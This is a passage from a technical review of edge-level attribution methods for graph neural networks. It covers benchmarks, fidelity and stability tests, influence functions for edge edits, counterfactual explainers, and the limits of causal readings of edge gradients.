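In the Grid dataset, each graph in the positive class consists of a random graph with a 3 × 3 grid of nodes attached. The random graphs contain no squares, so a model needs to find only one square of four nodes to recognise the class. An explanation that scores those four nodes 1 and all others 0 would describe such a model perfectly. But the explanation's plausibility would be only 0.72, because the other five grid nodes get the same score as the nodes outside the grid.

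In their Grid-House dataset, graphs in class 1 contain both a grid and a house, and graphs in class 0 contain only one of them. Explanations with high plausibility also had high fidelity for class 1, but mostly had low fidelity for class 0. Longa and colleagues suggest that the models learned to recognise class 1 and predict class 0 whenever the evidence for class 1 is missing. If so, a class 0 graph contains no pattern for an explainer to find.

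More realistic data solves only part of this problem, because a model may not learn the intended rule even from a carefully designed dataset. Fontanesi, Tortorella and colleagues (2025) argue that synthetic benchmarks are too easy and make explainers look more capable than they are, while realistic benchmarks are so scarce that the results of a comparison can be due to chance. They propose building benchmarks from real graph classification tasks. *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) provides ground-truth explanations for molecules, and the generator in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* produces synthetic graphs designed to avoid known pitfalls.

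Rathee and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that the model uses the planted edges. They took nodes that a model had misclassified, linked each to ten training nodes with the same true label, and retrained the model. On Cora, this corrected 79 of the GCN's 88 errors. They then checked what share of the ten added neighbours appeared among each explainer's top 20 nodes. The share was 84% for GNNExplainer, 46% for the gradient and 32% for integrated gradients.

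The corrected predictions are reasonable evidence that the new links mattered, although retraining on hundreds of new edges could also have corrected some of them in other ways. But the comparison doesn't test edge gradients, because the gradient methods scored nodes by their features. GNNExplainer scored edges and passed those scores on to the nodes, which gives it an advantage when the task is to find added edges.

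### A model whose important edges are known

Another solution is to write the model by hand. In *A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers*, Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson (2025) built a GNN in which each node adopts the majority label of its neighbours. They define an edge as important if it belongs to a minimal set of edges whose removal changes the prediction. This definition also covers redundant edges, which deleting edges one at a time can miss.

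The area under the precision-recall curve measured how well each explainer ranked important edges above unimportant ones. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores about the percentage of edges that are important. On Cora, integrated gradients scored 99.5 and GNNExplainer scored 99.1. On OGBN-ArXiv, a larger and denser citation network, integrated gradients scored 92.1 and GNNExplainer scored 95.3. GNNExplainer ran for 10,000 steps because its results kept improving with more steps. This fits the suspicion that it had too few steps in the 2026 comparison.

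The benchmark doesn't include the plain gradient, which would do badly on this model. After the first layer, the model divides each node's vector by its length, so a node sends the same message whether its majority is large or small. Slightly weakening one edge into a neighbour of the target doesn't change the neighbour's message. So in a two-layer model, every edge two steps away from the target has a gradient of 0, including the important ones.

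The published formula for integrated gradients should also give these edges 0, because weakening all edges equally doesn't change the majority. Yet integrated gradients ranked the edges almost perfectly on Cora. The program may add a small constant to the length to avoid dividing by zero, which would give these edges tiny scores instead of zeros. This would fit Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson's finding that two other methods, deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation, gave many scores close to zero and ranked edges better when the model's weights were scaled down. If this is the cause, the high test scores depend partly on a detail of the software.

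They also found that explainers repeatedly and mistakenly gave high scores to edges leading into a neighbour whose own edge to the target was unimportant. Lowering those scores improved the result for integrated gradients from 92.1 to 96.9 on OGBN-ArXiv. This correction makes sense under their definition of importance, but it could remove real effects in a model where the neighbour's message opposes the prediction.

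### Whether negative evidence counts as important

A benchmark's result can depend on whether it ranks edges by signed or absolute value. In the three-neighbour model with gradients 2, −1 and 0, the logit is 1. Both rankings delete the edge with gradient 2 first, which lowers the logit to −1. The absolute ranking then deletes the edge with gradient −1, which raises the logit to 0, while the signed ranking deletes the edge with gradient 0, which leaves the logit at −1. The signed ranking therefore scores better if the test measures how far the output falls, but the absolute ranking might score better if the test counts any large change.

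The main benchmarks treat negative values differently:

| Benchmark | What it differentiates with respect to | Treatment of negative values |
|---|---|---|
| Nerini and colleagues, 2026 | Edge weights | Ranks the scores as the explainer returns them: signed for Input×Gradient, apparently absolute for Saliency |
| Longa and colleagues | Edge weights or node features | Describes importance by the size of the derivative, then rescales scores to between 0 and 1 |
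| *GraphFramEx* | Node features, averaged onto edges | Treats scores as positive weights |
| Rathee and colleagues | Node features | Measures sparsity by treating scores as a distribution, which can't contain negative values |

Rescaling signed gradients to the range 0 to 1 can give an irrelevant edge a higher score than an opposing one. For example, gradients of 2, −1 and 0 become 1, 0 and 0.33. Taking absolute values first gives 1, 0.5 and 0, so the opposing edge scores higher than the irrelevant one. Averaging signed edge scores onto nodes can also hide important edges, since a node whose edges score 2 and −2 gets an average of 0.

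Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson require every important edge to have a larger absolute score than every unimportant one. Suppose the target in a one-layer version of their model has three neighbours with label A and one with label B. The model predicts A, and the gradients are 1, 1, 1 and −1. Removing any two of the A edges creates a tie, which counts as a changed prediction, so all three are important. The B edge is unimportant by their definition because removing it only strengthens the prediction. The gradients are correct for all four edges but violate the requirement because they have the same absolute value. However, the paper's correction for false positives applies a threshold of 0 to signed scores, which treats the B edge as unimportant.

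### Graphs unlike the training data

Fidelity tests run the model on graphs with parts missing. These graphs may be unlike any in the training data, so a fall in the output could mean that the deleted edges supported the prediction, or that the model handles unfamiliar graphs badly.

When removing part of a graph changes a model's prediction, it can be hard to tell whether the model relied on that part or the remaining graph is just unlike its training data. In the Stars dataset of Longa and colleagues, each graph has one to four stars attached to a random graph, and the class depends on the number of stars. When Longa and colleagues kept only the stars, every model predicted the class for three or four stars, even if there was just one. They conclude that the stars alone don't determine the models' predictions. But a graph made only of disconnected stars is unlike all the training graphs,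 so the models might count stars correctly in ordinary graphs and fail on these.

In 2023, Amara, El-Assady and Ying proposed GInX-Eval, which removes the edges an explainer ranks highest, fine-tunes the model on the reduced graphs so that it can adapt to missing edges, and then measures how much its accuracy falls. They found that many popular methods, including gradient-based ones, did no better than choosing edges at random.

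This is a serious challenge to the good results above, but retraining shows whether the deleted edges contained information that the rest of the graph lacks, which isn't always the same as whether the original model used them. Suppose every graph in a class contains both a house and a grid, and the original model uses only the house. A correct explanation marks the house. After the house is deleted, fine-tuning can teach the model to use the grid, so accuracy stays high and the explanation looks no better than random.

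### Small changes that alter the explanation

An explanation that describes the current graph well may change greatly when the graph changes slightly. In 2024, Jiate Li and colleagues showed that an attacker can make small changes to a graph that leave the model's prediction correct but drastically change the explanation.

Gradients can change this way in a simple model. Suppose the output is $\min(1.5,\sum_e\omega_e)$ and the model predicts the positive class when the output exceeds 0.5. With one edge, the output is 1 and the edge's gradient is 1. Adding a second edge raises the sum to 2, but the output is capped at 1.5, so small changes to either weight have no effect and both gradients are 0. The prediction is still positive, but the explanation has changed from one influential edge to none.

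Part of this change is justified. The first edge's deletion effect falls from 1 to 0.5 because the second edge can now partly replace it. So a changed explanation isn't by itself evidence of a bad explainer. Rathee and colleagues note that there is no principled way to choose changes that should leave an explanation intact. Comparing the change in the scores with the change in the deletion effects helps show how much of the change is justified. Here the gradient falls to 0 while the deletion effect falls only to 0.5, so the gradient exaggerates the change.

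The 2026 comparison measured stability by rerunning each explainer on the same graph, which doesn't test for this kind of fragility. Gradient methods scored 1.00 because they involve no randomness, and GNNExplainer scored 0.96 to 0.99 for edges.

### Fidelity scores that miss bad explanations

In 2025, Azzolin and colleagues showed that the same explanation can score high on one measure of fidelity and low on another. They also proved that only uninformative explanations can be perfectly faithful for some GNNs that never map different graphs to the same internal representation.

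In self-explainable GNNs, one part of the network selects a subgraph and another part makes the prediction from it. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) found that such a model can predict as accurately as possible while its explanations have nothing to do with how it infers the label, and that most fidelity measures can fail to detect this.

For example, suppose every graph contains a red node and a green node, whatever its class. The selecting part could determine the class from the whole graph, then pass on the red node for class 1 and the green node for class 0. The predicting part can then predict the same class from that node's colour alone, so the explanation has perfect sufficiency at that stage, even though the colour isn't why the graph belongs to its class. An edge gradient taken through the whole network could reveal edges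 that the selecting part used if the selection is differentiable. If the selection is a hard choice between nodes, no gradient passes through it, and testing those edges requires deleting them.

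## Can an edge attribution be read as a causal effect?

"The effect of this edge" can mean four different things, depending on what changes and what stays fixed:

| Change | What stays fixed | What the edge gradient gives |
|---|---|---|
| Nudging the edge's weight | The trained model and the rest of the graph | The exact rate of change |
| Deleting the edge from the model's input | The trained model and the rest of the graph | An approximation |
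| Deleting the edge and training the model again | The rest of the graph and the training procedure | An approximation of one part of the effect |
| Ending the relationship in the world | Whatever the relationship doesn't influence | Nothing, without further assumptions |

The first two changes are experiments on a trained model. Earlier sections covered how well the gradient predicts the result of deletion. People who ask what caused a prediction often mean the last two changes.

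### Experiments on the model

A statement about a neural network can be causal even though the network learned from correlations. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that an algorithm's inputs cause its output. If we delete an edge, run the model again and get a different output, the deletion caused the difference, because everything else about the graph and the model is identical in both runs.

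Janzing and colleagues distinguish the true features of an object from the numbers a program receives, to keep this claim separate from claims about the world. We can change the numbers without changing the object. We can therefore make the causal claim without knowing how the true features influence one another, but we can't draw conclusions about those features from it.

An experiment on the model can give a different answer from a comparison of existing graphs. Adapting an example by Janzing and colleagues, suppose that half of all graphs contain both edge $a$ and edge $b$, the other half contain neither, and the model's output is simply $\omega_a$. Graphs with $b$ have an output of 1 and graphs without it have an output of 0, so $b$ seems to matter. Write $\mathrm{do}(\omega_b=0)$, in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, for setting the weight of $b$ to 0 ourselves. Then

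$$\mathbb E[\Phi\mid \omega_b=0]=0,\qquad \mathbb E[\Phi\mid \mathrm{do}(\omega_b=0)]=\mathbb E[\omega_a]=\tfrac12 .$$

Setting $\omega_b$ to 1 also gives an average of 1/2, so $b$ has no effect on the output. Shapley values based on the first kind of average would still give $b$ a score of 0.25 in a graph that contains both edges. The edge gradient correctly gives $b$ a score of 0.

An edge gradient is a causal quantity in the limited sense that it is the rate at which the output responds to an intervention on one edge's weight. The intervention may produce a graph unlike any in the training data, such as one with $a$ but not $b$, but the response to that graph is still a property of the model.

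### Deleting an edge and training again

In node classification, a model often trains on the same graph that it makes predictions for, so an edge can influence a prediction through the model's parameters as well as through its messages. Suppose a one-layer linear sum model has a single parameter $w$ and a single training node. That node has neighbours with features 1 and 2, and the correct output is 6, so training sets $w=2$. Another node, far away in the graph, has neighbours whose features add up to 4. Deleting the edge that carries the feature 1 has these effects:

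| | Output at the training node | Output at the distant node |
|---|---|---|
| Original graph, $w=2$ | 6 | 8 |
| Edge deleted, $w$ still 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Edge deleted, model trained again, $w=3$ | 6 | 12 |

At the training node, the edge has a gradient of 2, which correctly predicts the fall from 6 to 4 in the fixed model. After retraining, the larger parameter makes up for the missing message and the output is 6 again. At the distant node, the gradient is 0 because no message from the edge reaches it, yet retraining raises the output by 4.

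Retraining a network for every edge would take far too long. An influence function estimates the result from the trained model alone. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks*, derive one that covers both deleting and adding edges. Let $f(\theta,G)$ be the quantity of interest for a model with parameters $\theta$ on graph $G$, and let $\epsilon$ control how far the edit has gone. The chain rule splits the effect in two:

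$$\frac{df}{d\epsilon}=\underbrace{\nabla_\theta f^{T}\,\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial\epsilon}}_{\text{parameter shift}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial A}\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial\epsilon}}_{\text{message propagation}} .$$

The message-propagation term contains the edge gradient. When an undirected edge between $u$ and $v$ disappears, this term contributes $-(\partial f/\partial A_{uv}+\partial f/\partial A_{vu})$ to the change in $f$. The minus sign is there because the weight falls from 1 to 0.

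To estimate the parameter shift, the method compares the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters on the original graph and on the edited one, for every training node. The difference shows which way the edit pushes the parameters. The method then sums these differences and multiplies the result by the inverse of a curvature matrix, which describes how quickly the slope of the training objective changes in each direction. To avoid computing the inverse directly, it uses an iterative approximation that runs for up to 10,000 steps.

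When a GNN is retrained after an edge changes, its predictions are affected by both the changed graph and the shift in the model's parameters. An edge gradient accounts only for the first effect. On Cora, the two effects had similar sizes but a low correlation with each other, so an edge gradient is a poor substitute for the full effect of retraining. Earlier influence functions for GNNs counted only the parameter shift.

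Heo and colleagues tested their estimates on three properties of a whole network: its validation loss, how much information from distant nodes gets through, and how different the vectors of adjacent nodes remain. For a four-layer GCN on Cora, the correlation between predicted and actual influence reached 0.95. With GIF, an older method, the correlation was 0.09 for information from distant nodes and 0.14 for differences between adjacent nodes. The new method's correlations stayed above 0.8 on other datasets and architectures, and its correlation reached 0.84 when 100 edges were added at once.

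Heo and colleagues didn't get the "actual" influence in these figures by training from scratch, though. For their own method, they fine-tuned the trained parameters on an objective that penalises moving far from the original parameters and outputs. For GIF, they retrained on the edited graph from the original starting point. GIF therefore had a different and harder target.

The value of 0.95 measures how well the method predicts a small adjustment of an existing model. The test uses an adjustment instead of retraining because a neural network's random starting point can affect its final parameters more than one piece of training data does, so a single retraining run is a noisy measure of what one edge contributed. Estimating what the model would have become without the edge requires an average over many retraining runs.

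A second experiment did involve training on edited graphs. Making the edits that the method predicted would reduce validation loss raised test accuracy from 81.0% to 82.1% on Cora, from 69.3% to 69.6% on Citeseer and from 75.6% to 76.4% on Pubmed. These gains are small, but edits chosen by GIF or at random gave almost no improvement.

The retraining question doesn't arise when a model makes a prediction for a new molecule, because that molecule's bonds had no part in training.

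### Ending the relationship

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, begin with a parent asking Ian, "If your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Ian might say yes because Joey inspires him, which is an example of contagion, or influence along ties. He might also say yes because the two became friends through a shared love of thrills, in which case Joey's jump has no influence on Ian's. This is an example of homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties.

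In a numerical example of the second case, half of the people in a town love danger, a trait that no dataset records. Those people go bungee jumping every summer, and the others never do. In nine out of ten friendships, either both friends love danger or neither does. Friends have no influence on each other's jumping.

A GNN predicts who will jump this summer from whether their friends jumped last summer. Its one sum layer adds up messages of 2.2 from each friend who jumped and −2.2 from each friend who didn't. For a person with one friend, the logit is therefore 2.2 or −2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, and no other model could predict better from this information. Ian has one friend, Joey, and Joey jumped.

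| | With the friendship | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability that Ian jumps | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| What Ian does if he loves danger | Jumps | Jumps |
| What Ian does if he doesn't | Stays at home | Stays at home |

The logit's edge gradient and deletion effect are both 2.2. Both values describe the model exactly, but if Ian's parents forbade the friendship, that wouldn't change whether he jumped. Retraining the model without the edge wouldn't reveal this either, because removing one edge from the graph of a large town barely changes the parameters.

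After the separation, 0.9 would remain a better forecast for Ian than the model's 0.5, because we would still know that he had chosen Joey as a friend. The 0.5 is the right probability for somebody about whom we know nothing. Deleting the edge removes evidence from the model's input, but ending the friendship doesn't change the hidden trait.

A positive gradient is also compatible with real influence, and more data of the same kind wouldn't show whether that influence exists. Shalizi and Thomas explain why using two friends, Joey and Ian. Joey's past behaviour is informative about his hidden trait, which is informative about Ian's trait because the two are friends, and Ian's trait influences what Ian does. Joey's past behaviour therefore predicts what Ian does whether or not it influences him. Adding Ian's own past behaviour to the analysis doesn't remove this connection, nor does assuming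 that all the relationships are linear.

The direction of a tie doesn't reliably reveal influence either. Christakis and Fowler proposed looking at one-sided friendships, in which Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian. If Joey's behaviour predicts Ian's better than Ian's predicts Joey's, that might indicate influence along the tie. But Shalizi and Thomas found such asymmetries in a simulated network with no influence. For the same reason, a larger edge gradient in one direction isn't evidence of influence in that direction.

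Connected people can also share circumstances. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this environmental confounding and treats both it and homophily as nearly ubiquitous in social networks. In its example of homophily, two students, Pat and Lee, become friends because both have recently been injured. The injuries also change their weight, so a change in weight appears to have spread from one to the other.

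Separating influence from homophily requires measuring the traits that affect the outcome, or those that affect who befriends whom. One study of an instant-messaging network matched users on 46 characteristics, but Shalizi and Thomas argue that unrecorded traits could still account for some of the apparent influence. Another approach compares a person's similarity to a friend with their similarity to someone they chose in the same way but who can't have influenced them. Any extra similarity to the friend is presumably due to influence. All these methods need information about people and their ties that the model's gradients don't contain.

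Even where no hidden trait is involved, an edge gradient can leave out part of a causal effect because it holds all the other edges and features fixed. After the quarrel, Ian might drop out of Joey's whole circle or take up a new hobby, and the gradient wouldn't include those consequences. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) criticises explanation methods, including counterfactual ones, for ignoring that a change in one input may cause a change in another.

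In chemistry, it is easier to test whether an explanation of the model also holds in the world. Baldassarre and Azizpour note that changing one bond can turn a molecule into a fundamentally different one or an invalid one. To check an explanation of a molecule's predicted solubility, they used chemical knowledge to choose changes that gave a valid molecule at every step. They turned single carbon–oxygen bonds into double bonds and then removed the oxygen atoms. The predicted solubility fell, which confirms the explanation of the model. A laboratory could measure the same molecules to find out whether their real solubility falls too.

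### Why did this person fall ill?

A gradient can differ from what people mean by a cause, even when the causal rule is known and there are no hidden traits. In Baldassarre and Azizpour's infection task, a sick person infects every non-immune person they have non-virtual contact with. The network predicts each person's state after one step.

When a healthy person caught the disease, the squared gradient gave high relevance to that person's own initial state, because the network would have predicted more infection at the end if they had been sicker at the start. But the person was healthy, so their own sickness can't have caused the infection. The gradient describes what would happen if the facts changed, whereas the question was which of the actual facts led to the infection.

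Baldassarre and Azizpour report that all the methods they tried on the infection task identified the relevant people and contacts. In a larger graph, the gradients pointed to the sick neighbour and the real contact. They also worked well for an immune person who stayed healthy. The feature for immunity had a negative gradient, meaning that without it the network would predict infection, and immunity was what had kept the person healthy. Gradients suit questions about what would have to be different for the outcome to change.

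These gradients were for features. Edge gradients score only connections, so the patient's own state can't get a high score unless the self-loop has one. But two sick neighbours are still a problem. If either contact alone was enough to infect the patient, removing just one would not have prevented the infection. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a model that has learned the rule exactly, the two contacts can behave like the redundant edges discussed earlier, whose gradients and single deletion effects were all 0. It would be wrong to conclude from those zeros that neither contact contributed to the infection.

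Baldassarre and Azizpour explained such a case with two networks. Every explanation method attributed the predicted infection to both sick neighbours when the network used sum pooling, but to only one when it used max pooling. The people, the contacts and the disease were the same, so the difference in the explanations comes from the networks. The network with sum pooling gave fuller explanations, but it wrongly predicted infection for an immune person surrounded by sick neighbours.

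Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can be treated as yes-or-no properties of a set of edges. The set is sufficient if the model makes the same prediction from those edges alone, and comprehensive, or necessary, if removing them changes the prediction.

| Explanation | Either contact is enough | Both contacts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| One contact | Sufficient, not necessary | Necessary, not sufficient |
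| Both contacts | Sufficient and necessary | Sufficient and necessary |

### Methods with "causal" or "counterfactual" in the name

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, turn these notions into scores. The probability of sufficiency is the share of graphs whose explanation is sufficient, and the probability of necessity is the share whose explanation is necessary. Their method, CF², looks for the smallest set of edges that meets both conditions. These are the results on a selection of molecules:

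| Method | Sufficient | Necessary | Average number of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 97.4% | 71.8% | 15.0 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 7.5% | 96.3% | 7.7 |
| CF² | 100% | 97.4% | 15.0 |

CF² unsurprisingly leads, because it optimises for the two conditions that the scores measure. The contrast between the other two methods is more informative. Removing three edges can break up a chemical group and change the prediction, even though those edges are only part of the group.

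The names of these scores come from Pearl's theory of causation, where the probability of necessity is the chance that an outcome wouldn't have happened without its cause. Tan and colleagues compute their scores by running a fixed model, so the outcome is the model's prediction. They nevertheless describe a benzene ring with a nitro group as the cause of a molecule's mutagenicity, its tendency to damage DNA. Their data can't support this claim. In the full dataset, 448 mutagenic molecules contain the structure and 1,953 don't, but they tested only mutagenic molecules with the structure and non-mutagenic ones without it. This selection guarantees that the structure predicts the label perfectly, regardless of what makes the other 1,953 molecules mutagenic.

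CF-GNNExplainer, by Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), searches for the fewest edges whose deletion changes a prediction. It assigns each edge an adjustable number and deletes the edge if the sigmoid of that number is below 0.5. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers to push the prediction towards another class while limiting deletions. The method then runs the original model on each candidate graph, with degrees recomputed and self-loops kept, to check whether the prediction changes. On three synthetic datasets, it changed most predictions by removing fewer than three edges on average, and its explanations matched the planted patterns with at least 94% accuracy.

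Unlike an edge gradient, the search can find groups of edges that matter only together, and it confirms every result by actually deleting the edges. But gradients still guide the search, so it can fail where they do. If either of two edges can saturate the output on its own, both gradients are 0 at the start and don't direct the search towards deleting the pair.

Most later methods also only delete edges, according to *ATEX-CF* (2026), whose own method can add them as well. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) argues that additions can be informative, since a method restricted to deletion can only return part of the existing graph. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) defines a counterfactual as the graph closest to the original for which the trained model makes a different prediction. An adversarial attack looks for the same kind of graph, and Lucic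 and colleagues say the two differ in intent. A small edit that changes the prediction may therefore expose a weakness of the model and correspond to no change in the real world.

Causal Screening, which Yuan and colleagues describe in their survey, builds an explanation by adding edges one at a time. At each step it adds the edge with the largest "individual causal effect", which is the edge that brings the prediction from the selected edges closest to the original. If there are two sick neighbours and either contact is enough for the prediction, the first contact picked is assigned the whole effect, because adding the second changes nothing. If the model needs both contacts, neither has any effect on its own, so the method has no basis for choosing which to add first.

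All of these methods change the input of a fixed model. They estimate how deleting single edges or groups of edges would change the prediction, often better than a gradient does. None of them retrains the model or tests what would happen in the world. In the bungee-jumping town, they would all identify Ian's friendship with Joey as both necessary and sufficient for the prediction.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

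*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some attributions can be useless even for questions about the model. The theorem covers methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

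Suppose a user wants to know which of two ways the model behaves near the current input, for example whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases. The user decides from that feature's score alone. Let sensitivity and specificity be the lowest probabilities of a correct decision over all models of the first and the second kind. The theorem states that for every rule the user might adopt,

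$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1 .$$

Tossing a coin already achieves 1. For any local behaviour and any score, the proof constructs a model that has both. This is possible because the score depends on how the model behaves between the baseline and the input, and that behaviour can change without affecting the model near the input.

The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients, which aren't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient perfectly separates sensitive models from insensitive ones if the changes are small enough, and that complete and linear methods can fail at the same task.

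The result from Bilodeau and colleagues does not carry over directly to integrated gradients for edges. It assumes that a feature can vary continuously in both directions from its current value, or at least take more than a few values, but an unweighted edge is either present or absent. It also assumes that the class of models contains the constructed counterexamples. This holds for ordinary neural networks, but Bilodeau and colleagues don't show it for GNNs, whose edges all share the same parameters. Integrated gradients can still fail in the same way on edges. In the three small models from the section on integrated gradients, every edge got a score of 0.5, although the models' gradients were 0.5, 0 and 1.

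Whether a score is wrong also depends on which effect it is meant to measure. Bilodeau and colleagues study functions of the form $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, and show that for certain baselines a complete and linear score has the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time. For example, suppose $n=2$, $a=0.75$, and $x$ is the weight of a model's only edge, with a baseline of 0. At weight 1, the slope is 0.5 and the integrated gradient is −0.25. The integrated gradient has the wrong sign for the effect of a small change in the weight, but it equals the deletion effect, which is negative even though the plain gradient is positive.

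Experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, none containing graphs, tested how well attributions predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output is sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets but no better than guessing on the images.

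Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on enough changed inputs to answer it. For continuous features, this can take many runs. In their example, checking whether a model is sensitive to any of ten pixels takes roughly 20,000. Unweighted edges need fewer runs because each is either present or absent, so 1,024 runs cover every combination of ten edges.
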